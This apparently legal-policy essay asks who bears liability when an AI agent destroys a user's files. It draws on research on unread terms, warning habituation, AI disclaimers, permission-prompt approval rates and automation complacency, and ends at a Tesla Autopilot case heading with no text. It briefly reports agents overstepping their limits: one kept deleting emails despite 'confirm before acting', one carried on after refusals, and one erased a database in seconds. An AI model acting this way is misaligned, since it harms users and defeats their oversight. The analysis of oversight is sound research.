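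She could also argue that the agent should have had *restricted credentials*, meaning login details or permissions that cover only the task. An agent asked to sort one folder then could not delete anything outside it. The provider would reply that the user chose what access to grant. That reply is persuasive if the setup screen offered a narrow choice and explained it, but not if the agent requested access to the whole disk by default. Restricted credentials would not protect files inside the folder, so she would have to show that hers were outside it.

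The third alternative is to ask for confirmation only before steps that the agent cannot reverse. This is still a permission prompt, but a user who sees one prompt a week has more reason to read it than one who sees fifty a day. The prompt could also describe the consequence in plain words, such as "This will permanently delete 4,200 files, including your ledgers". Software can usually detect whether a file deletion is permanent. When it cannot detect whether a step is permanent, it could ask for confirmation anyway.

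### An agent sold to run unattended

A manufacturer must design its product to be safe for reasonably foreseeable uses. Ryobi could treat sawing without guards as misuse because it had told buyers never to do so. A provider that advertises an agent as working while customers sleep would struggle to argue that leaving it unsupervised is misuse.

The provider could still argue that its notice and its advertising are consistent. That depends on what the agent does overnight. If it sorts files until it needs to delete one permanently, then waits for approval, the user can review that step in the morning and still get most of what she paid for. If it deletes files without waiting, the notice and the advertising conflict, and checking the results in the morning would not restore the files.

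This conflict also helps her under the risk-utility test. In *Uloth*, the safer design had to still let the machine do its work. Snapshots would let the agent work all night, but she would have to stay awake to follow the provider's own precaution.

If she had turned off approval prompts or snapshots that were on by default, the provider would compare her to Hood. But Hood had to take his saw apart, while a provider who supplies an off switch expects some customers to use it. New York law makes a similar distinction. According to Winston & Strawn, a claimant there can overcome a product-modification defense by showing that the manufacturer purposefully made the product usable without the safety feature. A provider could defend the switch more easily if it explained that deletions would become permanent than if it recommended the setting as a way to get more done overnight.

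## What people do with terms and warnings

The comparison between a notice and automatic snapshots used an invented figure, that one user in 20 follows an instruction to review commands. Researchers have measured what people do with online terms, browser warnings and AI disclaimers. Hardly anyone reads the terms. Some warnings stop most of the people who see them, while others have no measurable effect.

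### How few people read the terms

For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

The study tested an argument that economists often make against regulating standard contracts. If a minority of buyers read the terms and avoid the bad ones, sellers in a competitive market have to offer everybody decent terms to keep those buyers. One or two readers in 1,000 are probably too few to have this effect. Opening a license takes one click, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding it. The argument may hold up better for large businesses, which have lawyers to read their contracts.

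People who are shown the terms do little better. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service ran to 4,316 words, according to IBTimes UK, and an average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read them. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, and 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. Participants had little at stake because they thought they were evaluating a site before its launch, but most people who sign up for a $20 subscription probably don't feel that much is at stake either.

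The bookkeeper is still bound by her contract despite these figures, because courts hold people to terms they chose not to read. The figures matter more when a provider relies on its terms as a warning, because almost no users will see a mention of permanent deletion that appears only in paragraph 14.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a remedy that does not depend on people reading more. Sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavorable term only if they put it in a warning box with a standard border set by the government. The box would have to leave out anything consumers already expect and list the terms that matter most to them first. The bookkeeper's box would omit the duty to pay each month, while an unlimited indemnity would probably go near the top. The box would have to stay short, because people would soon give a box full of routine terms the same 51 seconds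 they give everything else.

### What has to happen before a warning works

A warning prevents harm only if users notice it, understand it, believe it applies to them and think obeying it is worth the effort. If half of the remaining users got past each of these four steps, only about 6 percent would obey. The line "AI can make mistakes", displayed permanently at the bottom of an agent's screen, loses users at all four.

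People soon stop noticing a warning that always looks the same, an effect called *habituation*. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that. A "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown, held attention much better.

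Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones, because a weaker response in a brain scanner does not prove that anyone behaves less safely. Participants installed apps and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end they heeded the warnings much less, although those whose warnings changed appearance still heeded most of them. In a separate test over a five-day workweek, attention partly recovered overnight but still declined from day to day. The bookkeeper had used her agent for six months, much longer than either test lasted.

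Even people who read a warning may misunderstand it. Many people first saw "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot, where a mistake is a wrong answer, so they may not realize that an agent's mistake could be erasing a folder.

Warnings become harder to believe as the software improves. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) predicts that many users will dismiss ChatGPT's disclaimer as boilerplate, and that mistakes will surprise people more as they become rarer, because the warning will stay the same while errors nearly disappear. Advertising makes this worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisors, points out that the organization posting the disclaimer also markets the system, and that calling a tool reliable invites people to treat its output as already checked.

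A user who believes the warning still has to decide whether to act on it. The warning doesn't identify which steps are risky, so following it means checking every step, and nearly every check will find nothing wrong.

### Browser warnings that stopped most users

Evidence from web browsers shows that users heed warnings more often than security researchers once thought. Researchers had believed that users ignored nearly all of them. The evidence also shows what a good warning needs.

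In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people in a laboratory simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. 97 percent fell for at least one. Some then saw an active warning, which interrupted them and made them choose what to do, and 79 percent of them heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning, which users could ignore without responding, so it was not significantly better than no warning. The researchers concluded that phishing warnings should interrupt the user's task.

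Sixty people in a laboratory are a small sample, and they may behave more carefully than they would at home. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided both problems by using data that Firefox and Chrome collected on more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings that a connection might not be secure.

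About 70 percent of users clicked through Chrome's warning about insecure connections, far more than clicked through Firefox's warning about the same danger, so Google's researchers suspected the design. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes a test of six versions, shown 130,754 times, that varied the images, the style and the number of steps needed to continue. One version copied the look of Firefox's warning. Google later released a new design that used visual cues to steer people toward the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37 percent to 62 percent.

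That result would help a claimant who has to prove that a better warning would have changed what she did.

The successful warnings appeared at the moment of danger, concerned a specific website, stopped the user and made it easy to leave. Leaving a suspicious website takes almost no effort, but checking an agent's command takes much more, so a warning with the same design might work less well in an agent's interface.

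### Disclaimers on chatbot advice

Experiments with AI disclaimers have mostly tested advice, which a person can still reject. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for disclaimers. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was often wrong by design, and answered again. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

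On the logic questions, people switched to wrong advice that differed from their own answer 56 percent of the time without the reminder and 44 percent with it. The reminder did not make them more reluctant to take good advice. Bo and colleagues divide how often people follow good advice by how often they follow bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement. On the jars, using a moderate definition of following advice, the ratio rose only from 1.32 to 1.38, a difference that could easily be chance.

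In the logic test, participants followed bad advice about a fifth less often, which a provider could cite to argue that notices prevent more than 5 percent of losses. But even if a notice prevented a fifth of deletions, snapshots would still be worth their cost in the earlier example, where notices would have to prevent 72 percent before that changed. The test also favored the reminder, because participants had already worked out their own answer and most finished in about ten minutes, too soon to get used to the reminder. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use.

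Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3 percent without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 means no effect), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser, so a warning had little trust to reduce. The title therefore overstates the evidence, and a customer who relies on her agent every day might react differently.

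A much larger experiment found that a warning can change what people think of an AI system without clearly changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had had. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. Some people saw a permanent banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a banner that added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another group also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

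Ibrahim and colleagues report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The label about agreeing with the user lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and people's likelihood of using it again by 0.15. It lowered their belief that they had been in the right by only 0.08 and raised their willingness to make up by 0.06. Neither of these last two changes was statistically significant, and adding the sentence about harm made no clear difference to either measure.

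Despite these results, the labels may have had some influence on people's judgment. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their data cannot rule out a slightly larger effect on whether people thought they were in the right. Still, any such effect of a disclaimer is small. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

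Interrupting people with a general warning does not solve the problem. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 669 people were given an AI-written paragraph stating their political views and asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Some had to dismiss a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the AI's paragraph and their own. One version cautioned that AI tends to make a writer's opinion seem more extreme, an effect people in an earlier study had said they disliked. Without a pop-up, people edited the AI's text 23.1 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8 percent of the time. None of the pop-ups significantly changed either figure.

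Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings that were specific but did not interrupt the user. Their browser extension highlighted passages in a chatbot's replies that seemed overconfident, invented or flattering, and explained the problem if the user clicked. Nearly all of the 45 frequent chatbot users who tried it for two weeks said they had become more aware of such problems, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots.

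Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods tried. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people trust right and wrong answers alike. This suggests that a list of the files an agent is about to delete would help more than a paragraph explaining the deletion.

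### Warnings about what an agent does

The experiments on advice probably overstate how well a standing notice works with agents, because the user may regain control only after the agent has begun or finished something important (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026).

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, ran one of the few experiments with agents. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, handling email or booking travel, using agents they had secretly tampered with. Participants saw a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that stopped them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

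In an experiment, participants who got a notice at the start spotted a problem 8.6 percent of the time. A standing reminder raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted them raised it to 25 percent. Only 24 percent of those who got the opening notice remembered seeing it. Before the experiment, 75.9 percent of participants said they often check an AI's work.

The alert helped most when the agent answered a question from a web search, where it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8 percent with the opening notice to 50 percent. The share rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel bookings and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. Li and colleagues think this is because checking an itinerary or an email takes more effort than checking a search result.

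Some participants also took the warnings as a sign of the agent's quality. People who had missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts, and one said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". If that is common, a notice could make users less careful while giving the provider something to cite against them.

These percentages are rough. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in one part of the paper and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the gap between 20 and 25 percent means little. Tampered agents may also be harder to catch than agents that make unintentional mistakes, and noticing a problem after the task does not prevent it. The alert also had the advantage of appearing only when something was wrong, which a real provider would have to work to achieve.

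The bookkeeper could still use the study to answer the claim that she was careless. If nine people in ten miss a problem after a general notice, her failure to catch one looks ordinary. The provider would reply that those people faced deliberate deception, while she only had to look at a list of commands. That reply depends on whether people read such lists when an agent asks for approval many times a day.

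### How an unenforceable disclaimer can still leave the user with the loss

A customer who ignored the terms when she signed up may read them for the first time after something goes wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts that a seller had obtained by fraud. Clauses that people had not read when signing still had a significant negative effect on them once they discovered the deception, although legal scholars had tended to assume that unread fine print has no effect on consumers. Courts will often refuse to hold a customer to a contract that the seller obtained by lying, so the clauses could affect people even where they might be unenforceable.

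The same thing could happen with a liability cap. Suppose a court in the bookkeeper's state would refuse to enforce hers. After the deletion, she finds in the terms that she can claim no more than $120. She remembers pressing "Subscribe", and she has no reason to think a company would publish a rule it couldn't enforce. If she complains, a customer service worker may quote the clause to her in good faith. The words "to the extent permitted by law" don't help her, because she doesn't know what the law permits. An hour with a lawyer might cost more than $120, so consulting one seems like a waste of money.

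Suppose 1,000 customers lose $12,000 each in this way. If 950 of them believe the void cap applies and give up, while the other 50 sue and recover everything, the provider pays $600,000 of the $12 million it owes, a saving of 95 percent. A valid cap of $120 per customer would have saved it 99 percent. In this invented example, a void cap that most customers believe saves the provider almost as much as an enforceable one.

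A provider may have an innocent reason to include a clause that some courts would reject, because it sells in 50 states with different rules and often cannot know which courts will enforce the clause. But it also has little reason to leave out a doubtful clause if the worst a court will do is ignore it.

It is uncertain how many people such a clause would deter, partly because Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied fraud. Someone who has lost $12,000 has more reason to get advice than someone who has lost $50, and businesses with lawyers are harder to discourage. Customers can also complain in public, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, and a company worried about its reputation may fix the problem whatever its contract allows. People are most likely to give up when their losses are too small to interest a lawyer and they have no audience for a complaint.

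The bookkeeper might also pay for losses that the law would not put on her alone. If her terms make her "responsible" for everything the agent does, she may pay her client the full $30,000 without asking whether the provider should share the loss.

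## Whether users can review what an autonomous agent does

A user who intends to follow an instruction to review an agent's commands may still be unable to. To prevent harm, she needs the agent to pause before it acts, and enough information to see what the action will do. She also needs the skill and time to judge the action, and the power to stop or undo it. If she can undo it, reviewing it afterward can make up for a missing pause.

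If most users lack one of these, a provider will find it harder to argue that a particular user was careless.

### What reviewers often lack

Users can depend on an agent to pause for approval only if the software enforces the pause. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Refusing a request may not be enough either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with those refusals.

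Many approval prompts show a command rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Even a full description of one step may not give the user enough information to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows messages to the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice data.

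Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log cut it to 33 percent. A screen that combined the same facts into a plain statement of the consequence cut it to 24 percent, although this last improvement could be due to chance. With that screen, people took about 33 seconds over each decision, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and refused slightly more harmless requests. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a bookkeeper whose agent has worked well for six months. Still, the experiment suggests that how well people review an agent's actions depends heavily on the screen, which the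 provider designs.

Even professionals can lack the skill to review what an agent does. Nearly half of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood what their agents did only partly or not at all. In a follow-up survey of 115 practitioners, 73 percent said they fully understood, but 63 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it reported. Professionals can also lack the time. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, decided "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

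### What people do with permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not say how many prompts this figure is based on. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't looking, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, though users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

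A controlled study gives a better measure of attention. A research company replaced one permission prompt in each test session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that decides which commands run in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

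The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had a reason to publish figures unfavorable to manual review, because it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The figures could also be used against Anthropic in court, because its consumer terms tell users to confirm the agent's actions independently.

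Yan's results are more favorable to human reviewers. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The group that had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. But the session averaged only about 11 minutes, including questionnaires, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the task did not call for.

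The two studies suggest that people can judge a few understandable requests fairly well but rarely notice one dangerous command in a long series of technical ones. After six months, the bookkeeper is more like the tired testers, unless her provider's prompts are rare and clear.

Participants in Yan's study reported feeling in control whichever permission system they used, although the systems differed in how much they blocked. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a user is supervising her agent.

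### Why people stop checking

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. People are bad at watching for rare events. An operator who no longer does the work also loses the skills she will need when the machine fails.

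*Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's checking of an automated system as it proves usually reliable. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. An agent's user usually has such competing tasks, because she bought the agent so that she could do something else.

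Complacency comes from trust in the system, while habituation to warnings comes from seeing the same message repeatedly. The decline among Anthropic's testers might reflect either one, or tiredness. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful with requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful.

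Some of this decline is sensible. If an agent has sorted 5,000 files correctly, checking the next one as closely as the first would waste time. But a long run of correct sorting is little evidence of how the agent will behave in an unusual situation, such as when the disk is full.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of experienced users. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

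That is plausible for work that unfolds slowly. But a rise in interruptions does not show that users caught more dangerous actions. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stepping in also would not have helped much at PocketOS, where the database was gone in nine seconds.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform most of the oversight these policies expect. He thinks such policies also make flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. A court could reasonably ask for similar evidence from a provider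 that blames a user for not reviewing an agent's actions.

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when the person nearest to an automated system is blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

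The idea fits a user who pressed "Approve" on a command she could not understand, but it fits less well when the user had real choices. The bookkeeper chose the agent, decided which files to give it, and benefited from the time it saved, whereas pilots and plant operators do not usually choose their equipment.

### Twice as much code and less human review

Evidence from one software company appears to show that people can supervise far more AI work than these studies suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025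 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

The company did not rely on more human review to achieve this result, which a provider could cite as proof that people can delegate much more work to AI without losing control of quality. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

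The steady rate of reversals therefore cannot show that people were catching the agents' mistakes. The AI-written code may have been good, the automated reviewers may have caught its faults, or the faults may not have been discovered yet. He and his colleagues caution that counting reversals misses defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. They also checked whether developers opened unusually many bug fixes after an AI-written change and found no sign of it, though they call that evidence only suggestive.

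The drop in human review may not be universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use in open-source AI projects. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

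The company's developers had safeguards that few agent users have. A change in a pull request waits until a person or an automated reviewer accepts it, and developers can usually reverse it later. The bookkeeper had no colleagues or automated reviewers checking the agent's work, and her files had no version history. If anything, the study supports giving agents more freedom where other safeguards exist, so it gives little support to a provider whose only safeguard was an instruction to review.

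### How much harm a reviewer prevents

If a user inspects a random 10 percent of an agent's actions and spots half of the harmful ones among them, she catches 5 percent of all harmful actions. She prevents even less harm if she inspects some actions after they have taken effect.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a year, 20 of which would cause permanent harm, and the user catches one of those 20. She would catch ten if she could inspect every action and still spot half of the harmful ones, but people pay less attention as the number of prompts grows. Some of the rates in the table come from the experiments, and others are invented.

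| How she reviews | Harmful actions she inspects in time | Share of those she spots | Harmful actions she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action in ten, at random | 10% | 50% | 5% (1 of 20) |
| Every action, at the testers' average | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% (about 3 of 20) |
| Every action, as attentively as the testers after 50 prompts | 100% | 5% | 5% (1 of 20) |
| Irreversible actions only, with clear prompts | 80% | 75% | 60% (12 of 20) |
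| Nothing until the next morning, with no undo | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Everything the next morning, with undo for 90% of harmful actions | 90% | 50% | 45% (9 of 20) |

A tired user who checks every action catches no more harmful ones than an alert user who checks only a tenth. The user who sees only irreversible actions does best, but her result depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the software correctly identifies 80 percent of the harmful actions as irreversible. The other is that she does about as well as the volunteers who saw the clearest screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were unsafe. If she spotted only half as many, she would catch 30 percent of the harmful actions.

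Reviewing selectively also saves a lot of time. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 decisions a year would take about 92 hours. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, she would spend 44 minutes a year on 80 decisions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of that sample, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions, so the share for an agent that sorts and deletes files could be much higher.

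None of these rates reaches the 72 percent at which, in the earlier example, a notice would make automatic snapshots poor value.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

*Approval of every step* gives the user a pause before each action and, if the software works properly, the power to refuse it. She can follow an instruction to review a ten-step job with readable prompts, but if a job has hundreds of technical steps, she cannot be expected to think about each one before approving it. Anthropic itself advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". That advice is sensible, but it weakens the position of any provider that expects its users to approve every action as a precaution.

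Asking users to approve only irreversible steps is the most promising arrangement, because it saves their attention for decisions where a mistake can't be undone. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Users can realistically follow an instruction to review these steps if the prompt states the consequence in words they understand.

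This approach does not solve everything. The auditor example shows that steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful result, so the software has to keep track of earlier steps. There is also little evidence that people pay closer attention when they see fewer prompts. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance that could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the out-of-task actions that reached them, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw, and 11 prompts in a few minutes is still a lot.

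When an agent runs unattended, the user cannot follow an instruction to review each command before it runs. She can still limit the agent's access and make backups beforehand, and read a log afterward. OpenAI's November terms call for clear instructions and limits, which she can also provide before the run starts.

Users could still follow a narrower instruction while letting the agent run unattended at other times. Anthropic recommends that users of auto mode personally review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", meaning the live systems that customers depend on. A professional can recognize such a change and plan to be present for it. A bookkeeper might similarly be told to stay at the computer whenever the agent is clearing out old files.

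Users need to know what the provider expects of them under any arrangement. Treude notes that coding tools rarely display the duty to check output in the product, so developers may see it only when they open an account.

### Users who turn the prompts off

According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do, with some reports involving both. These figures do not show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

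A provider has a good argument that such a user took on more of the risk. She made a deliberate choice, usually to save time, and she gave up her last chance to stop a bad command. A jury may well assign her more fault than someone who merely overlooked one prompt among hundreds.

But a provider that blames the bookkeeper for switching off the prompts normally has to prove that her choice helped cause the loss. If people refuse only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, she would probably have approved this one. The provider's argument is much stronger if the prompt would have stated plainly that the agent was about to delete her ledgers, because most people might have refused that. So the vaguer a provider's prompts are, the less it can blame a customer for switching them off. The provider can reply that averages prove little about one person, and that the bookkeeper knew her own files better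 than any tester knew a practice project.

What a user chooses in place of manual prompts also matters. By Anthropic's figures, switching to auto mode reduces her risk, so a jury should hesitate to call that careless. If she bypasses every check, she also gives up the automated one, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test, so her decision is much more likely to be a cause of any resulting harm.

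Sometimes the user did not choose to let the agent run without approvals. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. On that view, a provider that ships an agent set to run without approvals has chosen much of the risk, and an employer that imposes the setting has chosen some of it for its staff.

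The provider might have a stronger argument that the bookkeeper was at fault for not backing up her ledgers than for not reviewing the agent's commands, because she could have made a backup without understanding the commands.

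## How courts have treated warnings about automated systems

No court appears to have decided how much an instruction to review an AI agent's work counts against a user when the agent causes a loss. The closest rulings concern a car that kept steering while its driver looked for his phone, and chatbots that gave people false information.

### How a provider can blame the user

To prove comparative fault, the provider would show the jury the instruction to review commands and logs suggesting that the bookkeeper approved the deletion command without reading it. That evidence is useful, but ignoring an instruction is not careless if a reasonable person could not have followed it.

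In product liability cases, many courts also refuse to blame a user merely for failing to discover a defect. In *General Motors Corp. v. Sanchez* (1999), Lee Sanchez bled to death after his pickup rolled backward and pinned him against a gate, and his family blamed the transmission. The Texas Supreme Court held that he had no duty to discover or guard against a transmission defect. But it upheld the jury's finding that he was 50 percent responsible, because a careful driver secures a truck before getting out. By that reasoning, failing to spot one bad command in a long list resembles failing to discover a defect, while keeping no backup is more like failing to set the parking brake.

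*Misuse* means using a product in a way its seller could not reasonably foresee. Sellers generally have to allow for improper uses that they can foresee, even if they did not intend them. A provider could cite the review instruction to show that it never intended users to approve commands blindly, but it could hardly argue that this was unforeseeable if its own data show users approving nearly every prompt.

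*Assumption of risk* applies when a user knew about a particular danger, understood it and chose to face it anyway. The provider would offer its notices as evidence of what she knew. A notice that the agent makes mistakes is much weaker evidence than a prompt warning that the next command will permanently delete her ledgers. In many states this defense is now part of comparative fault, so it reduces her damages rather than ending her claim.

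### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in his Tesla Model S, from Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone trying to book a flight with an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

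The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had not braked or sounded an alarm about them.

Tesla had repeatedly warned McGee about automatic steering. Before he first used it, he had to accept on the touchscreen that he should use it only if he was willing to pay close attention. Each time he switched it on, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, limited the feature to highways and limited-access roads and warned that ignoring the instructions could cause death.

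Tesla's publicity had given a different impression. A commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and in 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his purchase. He had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel.

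Tesla's records also showed that McGee often ignored its alerts. If a driver ignored enough of them, the car imposed a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### The ruling on Tesla's warnings

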